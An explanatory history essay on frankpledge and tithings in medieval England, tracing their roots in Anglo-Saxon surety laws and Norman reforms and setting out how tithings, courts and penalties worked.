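# Frankpledge and Tithing Groups in Medieval English Policing

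## Keeping order without a police force

Frankpledge was a system of compulsory suretyship in medieval England. It put most men, and boys from the age of twelve, into groups of nominally ten, called tithings. If a member was accused of a crime and the others failed to bring him to court, the whole group had to pay a penalty. The name first appears in the early twelfth century. The system was at its height in the thirteenth century and began to decline during the fourteenth.

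An invented case shows how frankpledge affected people. One night in the 1260s, someone steals two sacks of wheat from a barn in an English village. A neighbour recognises a labourer called Adam carrying one of the sacks and shouts. People come running, but Adam reaches the woods and nobody in the village sees him again. Some years later, the king's judges come to the county. A jury of local men names Adam as the thief, and when he does not answer the court's call, the judges ask which tithing he belonged to. They order its nine other members to pay 80 pence between them, although none of them took any wheat. Each owes a little under ninepence, about a week's wages for a labourer.

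The king took money from the other nine men in Adam's tithing because he had so few people of his own to send after Adam. Each of England's thirty-nine counties had a sheriff as the king's chief officer, and one man sometimes held two counties at once. Many of the bailiffs who worked under the sheriff had bought or rented their posts and wanted to recover the money. Most people lived in villages and hamlets surrounded by wood, heath and other open country, where a suspect could get away quickly and stay out of reach. Summerson (1996) argues in *Maitland and the Criminal Law in the Age of Bracton* that arrests in such a landscape were always going to be hard.

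Neighbours had detailed local knowledge that no sheriff's office held. At the Hertfordshire sessions of 1248, the jurors of three districts reconstructed the last walk of a murdered mason, Alexander, two and a half years after his death. They told the judges where he had eaten, whom he had spoken to on the road to Royston, and that he had been wearing a blue gown. Villagers also did much of the physical work of custody, sometimes without help from officials. The people of Edlesborough in Buckinghamshire caught Adam Spregy in the middle of a burglary and asked the sheriff three times to take him into the county gaol. The sheriff refused each time, and Spregy eventually escaped. Summerson thinks the sheriff probably refused because he wanted a bribe.

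### Counties, hundreds, villages and manors

*The History of English Law Before the Time of Edward I*, by Pollock and Maitland, first published in 1895, gives the fullest older account of this system. The county was the largest unit. It was divided into hundreds, districts with their own courts, which were called wapentakes in parts of the north and east. Some hundreds in the south covered no more than two square miles, while those in Lancashire averaged about 300 square miles. Each hundred contained several villages, recorded as vills or townships.

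The village as such had no court, but its people had to arrest wrongdoers, follow the trail of stolen cattle and guard any prisoner whom officials left with them. If a fugitive took refuge in a church, they had to watch the building to stop him escaping. At Fosdyke in Lincolnshire the coroner, who recorded serious crimes for the king, refused to come for less than a mark, and the villagers stood guard for forty days.

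A manor was a lord's estate with a court for his tenants. Many of those tenants were villeins, unfree people who held land at the lord's will and according to the custom of the manor. A manor and a village often covered the same land, but a village could also contain several manors. According to *Local Law Courts in Late Medieval Durham* (Liddy and Britnell, 2023), the manor court and the hundred court were the two main providers of justice in the countryside by the thirteenth century.

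The courts that matter for frankpledge, roughly as they stood around 1270, were these:

| Court | When it met | Who presided | Its part in dealing with crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| County court | Monthly | The sheriff | First steps in some prosecutions; declaring outlaws |
| Hundred court | Every three weeks | A bailiff, or the steward of a lord who held the hundred | Mostly debt and trespass, but villages also reported violence and theft there |
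| Tourn | Twice a year in each hundred | The sheriff | Inspecting tithings, penalising petty offences, collecting the names of serious suspects |
| Leet | Usually twice a year | A lord's steward or a town's officers | The same work as the tourn, in private or municipal hands |
| Manor court | Varied | The lord's steward | Estate custom and minor punishments |
| Eyre | At intervals of years | The king's travelling justices | Trying serious crime and reviewing how everyone else had performed |

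Lords controlled much of this system. Pollock and Maitland report that in 1265 the king held only sixteen and a half of Wiltshire's thirty-nine hundreds, and that in thirteen the lord claimed the right to exclude the sheriff's tourn. Lords valued these courts partly because they kept the money from penalties.

Tithings faced their largest reckoning at the eyre, which was often held years after the events it examined. The London Archives' *Murder most medieval* describes a visit to London in 1244 by justices who had not been there for eighteen years and who reviewed the whole period. Gloucestershire waited almost as long, from November 1203 to 1221, though its eyre of 1248 followed a gap of only seven years. A tithing could therefore be fined because someone had fled when some of its members were still children.

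The justices judged communities as readily as individuals. In 1202 they were about to penalise the whole county of Lincolnshire because its account of some proceedings differed from the coroners' rolls, and the county offered £200 to avoid the penalty. Villages, hundreds and counties faced so many charges that a charge on a tithing of ten men was not unusual.

### Pledges, alarms and penalties

A surety, or *borh* in Old English, guarantees that another person will appear in court or pay what they owe, and loses money if that person defaults, much like someone who stands bail today. A surety usually takes on one obligation for one person, but the members of a tithing were sureties for one another at all times, even when no one had accused any of them.

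Serious cases could begin with a private accusation, then called an appeal, but increasingly they began with presentment, a sworn report by local men naming offences and suspected offenders. The same killing or theft might be presented several times, first in the hundred court, then at the tourn and in the county court, and perhaps years later at the eyre. Summerson thinks this repetition was deliberate. He identifies publicity and exclusion as the two principles of thirteenth-century law enforcement: everyone should know who was under suspicion, and people with no settled place should be kept out.

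People first made a crime public by raising the hue and cry, an alarm of shouts and horn blasts. Anyone who heard it had to join the pursuit, which could be dangerous. When bandits attacked a house near Westbury in Gloucestershire one night, they killed one of the neighbours who answered the hue and wounded another. Whether someone had raised the hue could also determine whether an act of violence was lawful. A Yorkshireman who caught and beheaded his brother's two killers faced outlawry because nobody had raised it beforehand.

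An amercement was a money penalty that a court imposed on someone "in mercy", meaning at the mercy of the king or a lord. Strictly, a fine was a sum that a person offered to settle a matter, though the two terms later merged in meaning. The presiding officer declared someone in mercy, and in local courts two or more of the men attending then swore to set a just amount. Magna Carta in 1215 required royal amercements to match the gravity of the offence and to leave a villein the means to work his land.

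Courts constantly amerced (fined) people, often for not turning up. In a case translated in *Judicial Records (1220-83)*, a widow, Agnes, accused five men of being accessories to a killing. The village of Spernall, where they lived, did not appear before the justices, so it was "in mercy for default" and was ordered to appear the next day. It then came and admitted that all five had been living there.

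Courts used outlawry against suspects whom nobody could catch. After an eyre, the county court publicly called for the suspect at four successive monthly sessions, and if he stayed away it declared him an outlaw at the next. He forfeited his movable goods, and anyone could arrest him on sight, or kill him if he resisted or ran. Moving to another county did not make him safe, because officials exchanged information. Officials in Buckinghamshire caught John le Mazun, an outlaw from Northamptonshire, who escaped execution only by fleeing to a church and abjuring the realm, which meant confessing to a coroner and swearing to leave England for good.

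Historians disagree about how much outlawry achieved. The Gloucestershire eyre of 1221 dealt with about 363 killings. By Summerson's count, 27 killers had been hanged and 25 had abjured the realm, while 137 suspects were already outlaws or on the way to becoming so. Nobody could name the killers in some 184 of the cases. Maitland, reading the same roll, thought the eyre "a very wretched failure" as a way of bringing accused people to trial. Summerson replies that this treats outlaws like unknown killers, when the community had identified the outlaws, stripped them of their goods and driven them out. That seems right, but the evidence for outlawry's effect comes largely from outlaws who were caught, and a man who settled three counties away under another name would have left no trace in it. Summerson himself accepts that nobody can measure the effect exactly.

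### What the nine neighbours paid for

The nine men in the invented case paid because Adam was not in court, not to make good the wheat or as punishment for theft. Pollock and Maitland found from the rolls of the travelling justices that the rule was strictly enforced. If an accused man did not appear, the justices amerced his tithing or, if he had not been in one, the village that had let him live there outside the system. If the nine had delivered Adam to court, they would normally have owed nothing, even if he was then hanged.

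In the Gloucestershire roll of 1221, clerks often noted the tithing of a man who had fled, but not that of a convicted felon because, as Summerson explains, it was irrelevant by then. Like a tithing that failed to produce its member, a hundred owed money for a robbery under the Statute of Winchester of 1285 if it did not produce the robbers.

Under frankpledge, a tithing was penalised when a member failed to appear in court. A tithing with a thief in it could avoid the penalty either by keeping him honest or by holding him so that he could be brought to court. Medieval and modern writers often describe the members more loosely as responsible for each other's good behaviour. This is partly right, because members swore to keep the peace and a man with a violent or thieving neighbour had reason to worry about him, but good behaviour was at most an aim of the system.

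### Money and wages

Twelve pence made a shilling and twenty shillings made a pound, so a pound was 240 pence. Courts constantly used the mark, which was worth 160 pence, or thirteen shillings and fourpence. It was a unit for reckoning, and no English coin had that value.

*The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2015) puts an unskilled man's average wage at between 1.30 and 1.34 pence a day in every decade from the 1260s to the 1290s. Women doing casual work earned roughly 0.9 to 1.1 pence. A mark was therefore about 120 days' wages for a labouring man. The half-mark in the invented case was about 60 days' wages, a heavy sum for one man but bearable when split among nine. A sheriff of Warwickshire took 100 shillings, some 900 days' wages for a labourer, to leave the gentleman-gangster Robert de Castello alone.

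These conversions are rough because many villagers lived mainly off their own land and handled little money. Some had almost nothing for a court to take. Nineteen of the fugitives in the Gloucestershire roll of 1221 belonged to tithings and owned no movable goods.

### What the records can show

The evidence for the period before about 1190 is mostly law codes and other texts in which kings and churchmen set out what ought to happen. A law code is good evidence that somebody in authority wanted sureties, but not that a given village had them. Hudson, in *Kings and Crime*, warns that historians disagree on how far courts ever applied the Anglo-Saxon texts as practical law. Scribes could go on copying a rule long after it had stopped mattering. Official accounts of trials begin only at the end of the twelfth century, so a practice that first appears in them may be much older.

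Legal treatises explain how the parts of the system fitted together, which court records almost never do. The most important one for frankpledge is the thirteenth-century book attributed to Bracton, a royal judge, but it can mislead. It gives much more space to the private appeal than to presentment, and Maitland, who believed that it described the 1250s, concluded that the appeal was still the normal way to prosecute a felon. Later scholarship dated most of the text some thirty years earlier. Maitland's conclusion also conflicts with the court rolls. In Gloucestershire, only eight killers had become outlaws through appeals before the eyre of 1221, while the justices themselves initiated the outlawry of 129.

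Eyre rolls are the best source for what happened when a suspect fled. The roll translated in *Crown Pleas* (2023) opens with the sheriffs and coroners who had served since the last eyre, then takes the cases hundred by hundred, with twelve men appearing for each hundred. Such rolls record many names, accusations and penalties, but their information on tithings is incomplete. The Gloucestershire clerks of 1221 left out the tithings of convicted men and did not note whether about forty fugitives and suspected killers had belonged to one.

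Jurors could also lie. At the Sussex eyre of 1248, the Eastbourne jurors reported that Remigius de Esthalle had drowned himself. The justices checked the coroner's roll, questioned the man who had found the body, and learned that Remigius had fallen from his horse into the sea and that the men of Eastbourne had hated him. Nobody can know how many false reports went unchallenged. The eyre records also end early. According to The National Archives' *Records of itinerant justices and other court records*, regular eyres stopped in 1294, and the last eyre to leave any records sat in Kent in 1348.

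For the later period, the main evidence is manor court rolls, which survive in many collections from the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. They are the sources closest to daily life, but Mulholland (2022), in *Trials in manorial courts in late medieval England*, points out that they were primarily financial records. The lord took the court's income, and the steward or bailiff who compiled the roll was not mainly interested in how the court worked. The rolls can therefore show who owed money and for what, but seldom whether paying it changed anyone's behaviour. A year with few entries may mean that the village was peaceful or that the steward had stopped asking about offences.

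## How frankpledge began: Anglo-Saxon sureties and Norman compulsion

English kings were demanding sureties by the early tenth century, and Londoners were organising themselves in tens by the 930s. Historians have argued for more than a century about when the two practices merged into frankpledge. Some think it had happened by the reign of Cnut (1016–1035), while others think William the Conqueror or his sons imposed the combination after 1066.

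Historians cite the surviving laws by king and number, so VI Æthelstan is the sixth text filed under King Æthelstan. However, local assemblies rather than kings drew up some of these laws.

Most of the clauses on surety are about theft. Lambert (2012), in *Theft, Homicide and Crime in Late Anglo-Saxon Law*, points out that English law prescribed death for thieves from the late seventh century but imposed only a minor royal fine for homicide. He finds no clear statement of a death penalty for killers until the late 1180s. A killing was mainly a matter for the two families, who could settle it by vengeance or by payment of wergild, the sum the law set on a man's life according to his rank. But the owner of a stolen ox often did not know whom to pursue. He needed other people to search, give evidence and hand over the suspect.

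### Answering for a kinsman or a dependant

The oldest English rules on surety applied only after an accusation. Under the Kentish laws of Hlothhere and Eadric, from about the 680s, a man charged at an assembly had to give his accuser a surety, and he owed the king twelve shillings if he refused. Under the laws of Ine, king of Wessex from 688 to 726, if a lord's dependant stole something and escaped, the dependant's surety had to pay the value of the goods. If the dependant had no surety, the lord paid.

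Alfred, who ruled Wessex from 871 to 899, opened his own laws by ordering every man to keep his oath and his pledge, meaning a solemn promise. Anyone who broke a lawful pledge had to hand his weapons and goods to his friends and spend forty days in prison on a royal estate, doing whatever penance the bishop set. If other men had stood surety for the promise, he also owed a payment for breaking their surety.

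This may have covered more than private bargains. Patrick Wormald, a historian of Anglo-Saxon law, connected the treatment of crime from Alfred's time onwards with an oath of loyalty that all free men swore to the king, and Hudson finds this suggestion very plausible. On that view, a thief had also broken faith with the king, who therefore had a reason to care whether men were reliable before anyone accused them. But Alfred's laws do not mention tithings or require everyone to have a surety.

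His son, Edward the Elder, ruled in II Edward that if someone accused a man of theft, the people who had recommended him to his lord should stand surety for him, or other friends could do so. If nobody would, the authorities took security from his property. If he had no property either, they held him until judgement.

Æthelstan, who reigned from 924 to 939, made more use of the family. Under II Æthelstan, issued at Grately in Hampshire, a thief could leave prison after forty days on payment of 120 shillings (600 pence) if his kindred stood surety that he would never steal again. If he did, they had to pay his wergild or put him back in prison. A tithing in the thirteenth century could likewise avoid payment by handing over the offender.

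Æthelstan and his advisers worried most about men without lords. Such a man's kin had to settle him in a home and find him a lord at a public assembly. If they failed by the appointed day, he became an outlaw, and anyone who met him could kill him as a thief.

III Æthelstan, a reply to the king from the people of Kent, includes the rule that every lord should hold his men in surety against theft. A lord with too many men to supervise was to put a trustworthy reeve, or manager, in charge of each village. If the reeve did not trust one of the men, that man had to find twelve sureties among his kin. This arrangement was already systematic, but it worked from the lord down, and the villagers did not answer for one another.

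### Londoners in groups of ten

The closest early parallel to the tithing comes from London. In VI Æthelstan, from the 930s, the bishops and reeves responsible for the city recorded what they had agreed with the members of its peace-guilds, associations for catching thieves and sharing the cost of theft. The members formed groups of ten, and the senior man in each group directed the other nine. Ten of these groups made up a larger one, whose head and ten group leaders jointly kept the common money and the accounts.

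Each member paid fourpence a year into the guild's fund. When thieves took a member's animal, the fund compensated him at fixed rates: thirty pence for an ox, twenty for a cow, ten for a pig, and up to half a pound, or 120 pence, for a horse. The guild paid twelve pence to the first person to strike down a thief. Members had to follow the trail of stolen animals for as long as there was one. The leaders met every month and ate together. When a member died, each of the others gave a loaf for his soul and had fifty psalms sung.

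The Londoners' ten resembled the later tithing in its size and in having a head, but its members were not sureties for one another. They paid when a member lost a cow, but they were not liable for a member's thefts. The ten was a unit for collecting money and sending men out to search.

The same text suggests why a king might not have wanted to rely on families for surety: they could have good reason to shield a guilty relative. The guild members foresaw that a kindred might be strong enough to protect a thief, and agreed that they would then ride out in force with the local reeve and kill the thief and anyone who fought for him.

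Both the Kentish and the London texts are local replies to royal orders, so the orders had at least reached the people meant to carry them out. Pratt (2010), in *Written Law and the Communication of Authority in Tenth-Century England*, treats written law as part of this communication between king and localities. It is less certain whether the farmers outside London paid their fourpence every year.

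### The hundred and its tithingmen

The hundred appears as a working court in the Hundred Ordinance, a short text from the middle of the tenth century. The text carries no king's name, but editors usually list it as I Edgar. The hundred was to meet every four weeks. If theft called for urgent action, someone had to tell the head of the hundred, who told the tithingmen, and they all set out after the thief. Once they had dealt with him, the owner received the value of the stolen property, and the hundred and the thief's lord divided the rest of the thief's goods.

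Anyone who ignored the hundred's decisions owed it thirty pence the first time and sixty the second. The fourth time, he lost everything he owned and became an outlaw. Nobody could keep unfamiliar cattle unless the head of the hundred or a tithingman could vouch for them.

The ordinance does not define the tithing. A tithingman may have led ten men, as the senior man did in London, or been responsible for a small territory, as tithingmen later were in some southern counties. In either case he had police duties, and the ordinance does not make his tithing liable for a member who ran away.

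### A surety for every man

Edgar, who ruled all England from 959 to 975, extended surety from the accused to everybody. Under his law code III Edgar, every man had to find a surety, who had to make sure he did whatever the law required. If the man committed an offence and escaped, the surety bore his penalty. In a case of theft, the surety could recover his money by catching the thief within twelve months and delivering him to justice. In IV Edgar, the king repeated that everyone must be under surety, inside and outside the towns.

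Under Edgar's law, a surety took over the fugitive's whole liability, so he had more to lose than a member of a later tithing, who shared a penalty with his neighbours. Edgar did not specify who the surety should be. A lord, a relative or a prosperous neighbour could apparently serve, and a man with none of these would have struggled to find a surety.

Edgar's son Æthelred set out the details in I Æthelred, a law code from around the end of the tenth century. Every freeman had to have a trustworthy surety who would hold him to his legal duties. The surety had to pay if a man with a bad reputation fled to avoid the ordeal, in which a suspect risked injury or drowning so that God would reveal his guilt. He owed the accuser the value of the stolen goods, and he owed the man's wergild to the lord entitled to such penalties. An ordinary West Saxon freeman's wergild was 200 shillings, or 1,000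 pence. Each lord was surety for the men of his own household.

The king's reeve was to go to anyone whom all the people distrusted and place him under surety. Hudson quotes the penalty for a man who could find no surety: "he is to be slain and to lie in unconsecrated ground". These rules were hardest on people without connections. They also gave a lord or neighbour good reason not to sponsor anyone he doubted, since a mistake could cost him several years of a labourer's earnings.

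In the parts of northern and eastern England that Scandinavians had settled, whole communities may already have paid some penalties jointly. According to Domesday Book, the survey of 1086, anyone in Yorkshire who broke a peace that the king had personally granted owed compensation through twelve hundreds, at £8 for each. That could mean that twelve districts paid, but a "hundred" was also a sum of silver, 120 ores of sixteen pence, which comes to exactly £8. Stattel's *Legal culture in the Danelaw* re-examines the case for communal liability through the peace rules of III Æthelred, the code issued for this region at Wantage. These texts concern breaches of a special royal or official protection, whereas a tithing was liable for failing to produce a thief. Even if communities did pay jointly, this would be a precedent for frankpledge rather than an early example of it.

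### Cnut's double command

Cnut's second code, from the early 1020s, brought surety and tithing together in one clause, II Cnut 20. Archbishop Wulfstan of York drafted the code, drawing heavily on the laws of earlier English kings. In the translation printed as *Dooms of Canute*, every freeman over twelve "shall be brought within hundred and tithing" if he wants to be law-worthy and wergild-worthy. A law-worthy man could answer an accusation by swearing an oath with supporters. A wergild-worthy man's family could claim payment if somebody killed him. A man outside a hundred and tithing had none of the rights of a freeman, whether he had his own house or lived in another man's.

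The next command requires everyone to be "brought within a hundred and under surety", and the surety must keep him and see that he does what the law requires. The clause after that makes everyone over twelve swear not to be a thief or a thief's accomplice. Æthelstan's Grately code allowed no mercy to a thief over twelve caught in the act, and twelve remained the age of entry under frankpledge.

II Cnut 20 penalised a man who stayed outside the system but set no penalty for the other members of a tithing if one of them fled. Earlier kings had made sureties pay in that situation, so the liability of Cnut's tithing depends on whether it was also the surety. This is unclear because the law's references to tithing and surety may describe one requirement or two.

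### After the Conquest

Norman kings built on existing English law. *Maitland and Anglo-Norman Law* (Hudson, 1996) explains that Maitland thought William I meant to keep the old English law, because William ordered everyone to observe the law of King Edward the Confessor, with some additions of his own. The text containing this order, which historians call the Ten Articles of William I, also has a rule on pledges. An unknown compiler put the text into its present form in the early twelfth century, so its wording may not be the king's.

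The article requires every man who wishes to count as free to be in pledge, so that the pledge can bring him to justice if he commits an offence. If he escapes, the pledges must pay the amount claimed and clear themselves of any part in his flight. The Latin uses the singular for the pledge in the first sentence and the plural in the second. The plural need not mean a tithing, as some readers have thought, because the article does not mention tithings and a man in Edgar's time could also have had more than one surety. The article is weak evidence that the Normans invented frankpledge, because Edgar had already demanded nearly everything in it.

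The *Leges Henrici Primi*, or Laws of Henry I, a private law-book by an unknown writer from about 1114–1118, is much closer to frankpledge. Its eighth chapter provides for a specially full meeting of the hundred twice a year to check whether the tithings were complete and who had left or joined them. One man in each ten had charge of the other nine. Anyone aged twelve or over who wanted wergild and legal standing had to be in a hundred and tithing "or free pledge". Lords themselves were to hold their paid servants in pledge.

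Much of this chapter repeats II Cnut 20, including the distinction between householders and members of other people's households. The mention of free pledge is new and is the earliest surviving form of the name frankpledge. The Latin *vel* can introduce either another name for the same thing or a real alternative. The first meaning fits better, since a chapter about keeping the tithings full would make little sense if free men could opt out by finding another kind of surety. On this reading, tithing and pledge had become one institution within about fifty years of the Conquest.

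The *Leges Henrici* still mixes old law with current practice. Wormald (1996), in *Maitland and Anglo-Saxon Law*, thought that Maitland had let this confusion affect his view of justice before 1066. Historians risk the reverse mistake too, because a sentence copied from Cnut may add nothing to what we know about life under Henry I. The twice-yearly check of the tithings is better evidence, since Cnut's clause contains nothing like it.

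The Laws of Edward the Confessor removed the remaining doubt in the 1130s by stating that all the men in every village ought to be in groups of ten, so that if one offended, the other nine would bring him to justice. Despite its name, the text was another private compilation, written some seventy years after Edward's death.

### The murder fine

The usual explanation for a Norman origin is that a small foreign ruling class needed protection. Cannon, in the encyclopedia entry *frankpledge*, suggests that the system developed after the Conquest "perhaps to give some security to individual Normans in a hostile land". The best evidence that the Normans feared attack is the *murdrum*, or murder fine, which a hundred had to pay if a Frenchman was killed there and the killer was not in custody.

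William's articles put all the men who had come with him, or after him, under his peace. If one of them was killed, his lord had five days to find the killer. If he failed, the lord had to start paying the king 46 marks, and the whole hundred paid whatever he could not afford. Forty-six marks was £30 13s. 4d., or 92 times the half-mark that a tithing might owe in the thirteenth century.

By the time of the *Leges Henrici*, the deadline had changed to seven days and the hundred had become the main payer. Forty marks went to the king and six to the victim's relatives. Villagers could avoid the penalty by producing the killer or, in later practice, by proving that the dead man was English.

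This was unusual because, as Lambert argues, English kings before the Conquest left most killings to the families. A Norman soldier killed in England might have no relatives nearby to demand compensation or take revenge, and his English neighbours might be glad he was dead. The fine gave those neighbours a reason to find his killer. *Protection, Feud and Royal Power* (Lambert, 2009) examines the fine as one way that special royal protection for some people could have grown into a general ban on killing. Lambert finds the first secure evidence of such a ban at about the time of the Assize of Clarendon in 1166.

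Richard fitz Nigel, the royal treasurer, gave the official explanation for the fine in his *Dialogue of the Exchequer* in the 1170s. The defeated English, he wrote, had ambushed Normans in woods and other remote places, and the kings had responded by fining the hundreds. He added that the two peoples had since intermarried so much that nobody could tell English from Norman among free people. The exchequer therefore collected the fine for almost any secret killing unless the victim was plainly a villein. By then the fine was a source of revenue and had little to do with protecting foreigners.

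Even the murdrum fine, the strongest sign of Norman insecurity, may not have been a Norman idea. According to the Laws of Edward the Confessor, Cnut introduced it after his own conquest of England to protect the Danes who stayed when he sent most of his army home. Many historians dismissed the story, but Bruce O'Brien argued in *From Morðor to Murdrum* (1996) that it was broadly right and that William had revived an older penalty.

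The murder fine shows that William's government was willing to make English communities pay when they failed to deliver an offender. It also gave each hundred a reason to want effective tithings, since the hundred escaped the larger penalty if the killer's tithing produced him in time. But the fine fell on the hundred, which could pay it without having any tithings, and it concerned killing, while the early surety laws were mainly about theft. English kings had also wanted suspects brought to court for generations before the Normans arrived. The need to protect Normans could explain why a king made an existing system stricter, but it cannot show when that system began.

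### One institution or two?

William Alfred Morris set out the case for a Norman origin in *The Frankpledge System* (1910), which remained the standard book on the subject. He argued that the tithing and surety were separate institutions before 1066. The tithing was a territorial police unit through which the hundred pursued thieves, while surety was a personal relationship between a man and his lord, relatives or friends. In his account, the Normans joined the two by compelling the members of each tithing to stand surety for one another. W. L. Warren later accepted the main distinction, with changes.

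Felix Liebermann, the German editor of the Anglo-Saxon laws, had read II Cnut 20 differently. As a note in *Dooms of Canute* explains, he and his followers took Cnut's tithing to be a group of ten men who stood surety for one another. Wormald also dated frankpledge early. In papers published in 2014, ten years after his death, he held that it was essentially in place by Cnut's reign.

That conclusion suited Wormald's larger argument that Maitland and nearly all other commentators had "drastically underestimated the power and the aggression" of the Old English state. A government that could take an oath from every free man could presumably also enrol him in a group. Maitland's *History* did not examine the origins of frankpledge, as Hudson observes, so Morris had largely shaped the discussion.

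The texts develop unevenly:

| Text | Surety for every man? | Tens or tithings? | Members answer for one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI Æthelstan, 930s | No | Yes, in London | No, but they share losses from theft |
| Hundred Ordinance, mid-tenth century | No | Yes | Not stated |
| III and IV Edgar, 959–975 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| I Æthelred, about 1000 | Yes, for freemen | Not mentioned | Not stated |
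| II Cnut, early 1020s | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Ten Articles of William I | Yes, for men who wish to count as free | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| *Leges Henrici Primi*, about 1114–1118 | Yes | Yes | Implied by "free pledge" |
| Laws of Edward the Confessor, 1130s | Yes | Yes | Yes, nine for the tenth |

Cnut's wording is the best evidence for the earlier date. He required "hundred and tithing" and, a sentence later, a hundred and surety. The natural explanation is that the tithing provided the surety. This arrangement also makes practical sense, because a poor freeman without a great lord or rich relatives had to find someone to answer for him, and he already belonged to a small group of men who knew him.

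But Wulfstan often strung near-synonyms together, and he compiled Cnut's code from older laws. The sentence on surety closely follows the wording of Edgar and Æthelred, so he may have copied an old duty and set it beside a newer one. Cnut's rules for household men are a more serious difficulty. II Cnut 20 puts members of another man's household into tithings, while a later clause makes their lord their surety. If both rules applied as written, these men had both a tithing and a separate surety. Once frankpledge had developed, a lord who answered for his household did so in place of a tithing.

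This favours Morris, at least for household men. It does not prove that householders also had separate sureties, and a code assembled from several sources could easily contain an unnoticed overlap. A reader can still find a single institution in Cnut's code, but only by treating the rule about lords as an exception that Wulfstan failed to identify as one.

### Alfred's golden bracelets

In about 1125, the monk and historian William of Malmesbury wrote that King Alfred had divided the English into hundreds and tithings to stop the robbery that followed the Viking invasions. In his account, every law-abiding man belonged to both. A man accused of a crime had to produce sureties from them at once, and if he fled, the hundred and the tithing owed the king a penalty. William claimed that this kept such good order that Alfred could hang golden bracelets at crossroads and nobody dared to take them.

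Alfred's surviving laws contain none of this, and the hundred does not appear in any law until about half a century after his death. Malmesbury was describing something he knew from his own time and crediting it to the most admired English king. Still, he was born within about thirty years of the Conquest to one English and one Norman parent, and he must have met people who remembered England under William I. He evidently did not think the Normans had imposed tithings. That is slight evidence against the system being completely new in the 1070s, though a popular story about Alfred could easily have made people forget who had really tightened the rules.

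In William of Malmesbury's version, the accused man finds sureties in his tithing after the accusation, whereas under the later system his fellow members were already his sureties. Malmesbury may have been careless about the difference, or he may have recorded an intermediate stage in which a man usually found sureties in his tithing but the tithing had no standing obligation to provide them.

### A mistranslated name

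The word frankpledge probably comes from a mistake. The original English term seems to have been *frithborh*, "peace-surety", but someone heard or read the first part as *freo*, "free", so the Latin and French names mean "free pledge". Members of a tithing were not free to leave, and many were legally unfree. According to the Laws of Edward the Confessor, people in Yorkshire used a different English term, *tenmannetale*, a count of ten men.

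The English name *frithborh* suggests that English speakers were using the institution before French speakers and Latin writers described it, but the name could also have arisen after 1066. The confusion is easier to understand if the word was already familiar. However, *frithborh* appears in twelfth-century texts and not in the Anglo-Saxon laws, where the ordinary word is *borh*. English villagers still spoke English after the Conquest and would have needed a name for the groups the sheriff made them join.

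The murder fine has an English name too, since *murdrum* comes from the Old English *morð*, a secret killing. Wormald himself rejected this type of argument when he discussed lords' private courts. He believed the courts might have come to England with the Normans, although their vocabulary was English. He called that vocabulary "suggestive if hardly conclusive", a judgement that also fits frankpledge.

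### Counties without tithings

Some counties never had frankpledge, most of them in the north and others along the Welsh border. Its absence from the far north gives little support to either an Anglo-Saxon or a Norman origin, because Anglo-Saxon kings had little control there and the Normans took decades to establish theirs.

The border counties fit Morris's theory better. Shropshire and Herefordshire had hundreds and sheriffs before 1066, so a system Cnut imposed on the whole kingdom should have reached them. William gave this frontier to powerful earls soon after the Conquest. If the king's sheriffs then introduced frankpledge elsewhere, counties under the earls' control could have stayed outside it.

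The map of frankpledge is limited as evidence of the system's origins because it depends mostly on records from the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries. An earl who ran his own county in the 1070s could have let an older system lapse as easily as he could have refused a new one. Cnut's order may also have had little effect on the border. The pattern makes a Norman reorganisation more likely, but it does not rule out an earlier system there.

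### Law on parchment and law in the village

More recent work suggests that the choice between an efficient Anglo-Saxon state and an inventive Norman one is too narrow. Lambert, in *Law and Order in Anglo-Saxon England* (2017), describes a legal order that was "neither state-like nor stateless". Kings demanded severe punishments for theft, but communities did most of the work of keeping order. In his article on the tenth century, *Public Order and State Violence*, he argues that the measures against theft intruded heavily on ordinary people's lives. He also thinks that communities often failed to impose the harsh order their rulers imagined, because people were reluctant to be so cruel to men they knew.

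This matters for II Cnut 20 however one translates it. Even if Wulfstan did intend the members of a tithing to be one another's sureties, the clause would have had no effect where a village quietly let a thief run and the reeve did not ask about it. That outcome is less likely if the state was as strong as Wormald argues, and more likely if communities regulated themselves, as Lambert argues. No court rolls exist from the 1020s, so we cannot use them to tell which is right.

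Hudson warns that the laws can mislead about continuity even when the wording stays the same, because words change meaning. "Tithing" may be one of these words, referring to a police district under Edgar and a group of sureties under Henry I while lawyers went on copying it from one text to the next. Hudson also stresses Maitland's point that changes after the Conquest did not necessarily happen because of it. Henry I's officials could have tightened the tithings for the same reasons that had moved Edgar.

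Godfrey argues in *Frankpledge* that the system developed in late Anglo-Saxon times and became fully functional after the Norman Conquest. This middle position is probably the safest, since it fits Cnut's clause, the new check on the tithings in the *Leges Henrici* and the gaps on the Welsh border. Morris was right to insist that groups of ten and universal surety are not enough to make frankpledge. But the Normans did find most of the parts already in place, as Wormald held, and very probably some villages where neighbours in the same tithing already stood surety for one another.

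Historians on both sides accept that Edgar required every man to have a surety, that Cnut required every freeman over twelve to be in a tithing, and that a system combining the two existed by the 1130s at the latest. They cannot tell from the laws whether a tithing ever paid for a fugitive before 1066, or which king first required this. No surviving order introduces frankpledge. The Assize of Clarendon of 1166, the first royal legislation to mention it by name, treats it as an existing institution.

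## Who belonged to a tithing

In most of thirteenth-century England, a boy became answerable to the law at twelve. From then on he had to belong to a tithing unless his rank, property or place in someone's household gave him another kind of guarantee. In the Latin text of Harvard Law School Library's *Bracton Online*, Bracton states that every man, free or unfree, either was or ought to be in frankpledge or in another man's household. He listed several exceptions, and the court rolls contain more.

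### Joining at twelve

A boy joined a tithing at the view of frankpledge, the periodic inspection of tithings. English parishes did not register baptisms until 1538, so the court had to rely on what his family and neighbours remembered about his age. He swore that he would not be a thief or consent to one, and then entered a particular tithing. Where officials kept written lists, a clerk put his name under that of the tithing's chief pledge. Part of one such list survives from Norwich.

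A boy who joined a tithing became liable to outlawry. In the translation published by the Harvard Law School Library, Bracton explains that a court could not outlaw a child under twelve, because until that age he was not under any law or in a tithing.

Pollock and Maitland admitted knowing very little about how boys were assigned to tithings. They thought the lord or his steward usually decided, since most members were unfree and could not resist. Bracton, however, held that a chief pledge could take a man into frankpledge whenever he liked. Both may be right if the steward placed the village boys at the view and the chief pledge dealt with men who arrived at other times. Nobody knows whether a boy normally joined his father's tithing.

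Leaving a tithing was harder than joining one. By Bracton's rule, a man who had joined a tithing, or had followed the hue with it, could not withdraw when he pleased. Nor could a chief pledge dismiss a member at will. Otherwise a tithing could have expelled a man as soon as he came under suspicion, leaving him without sureties just when the court needed them.

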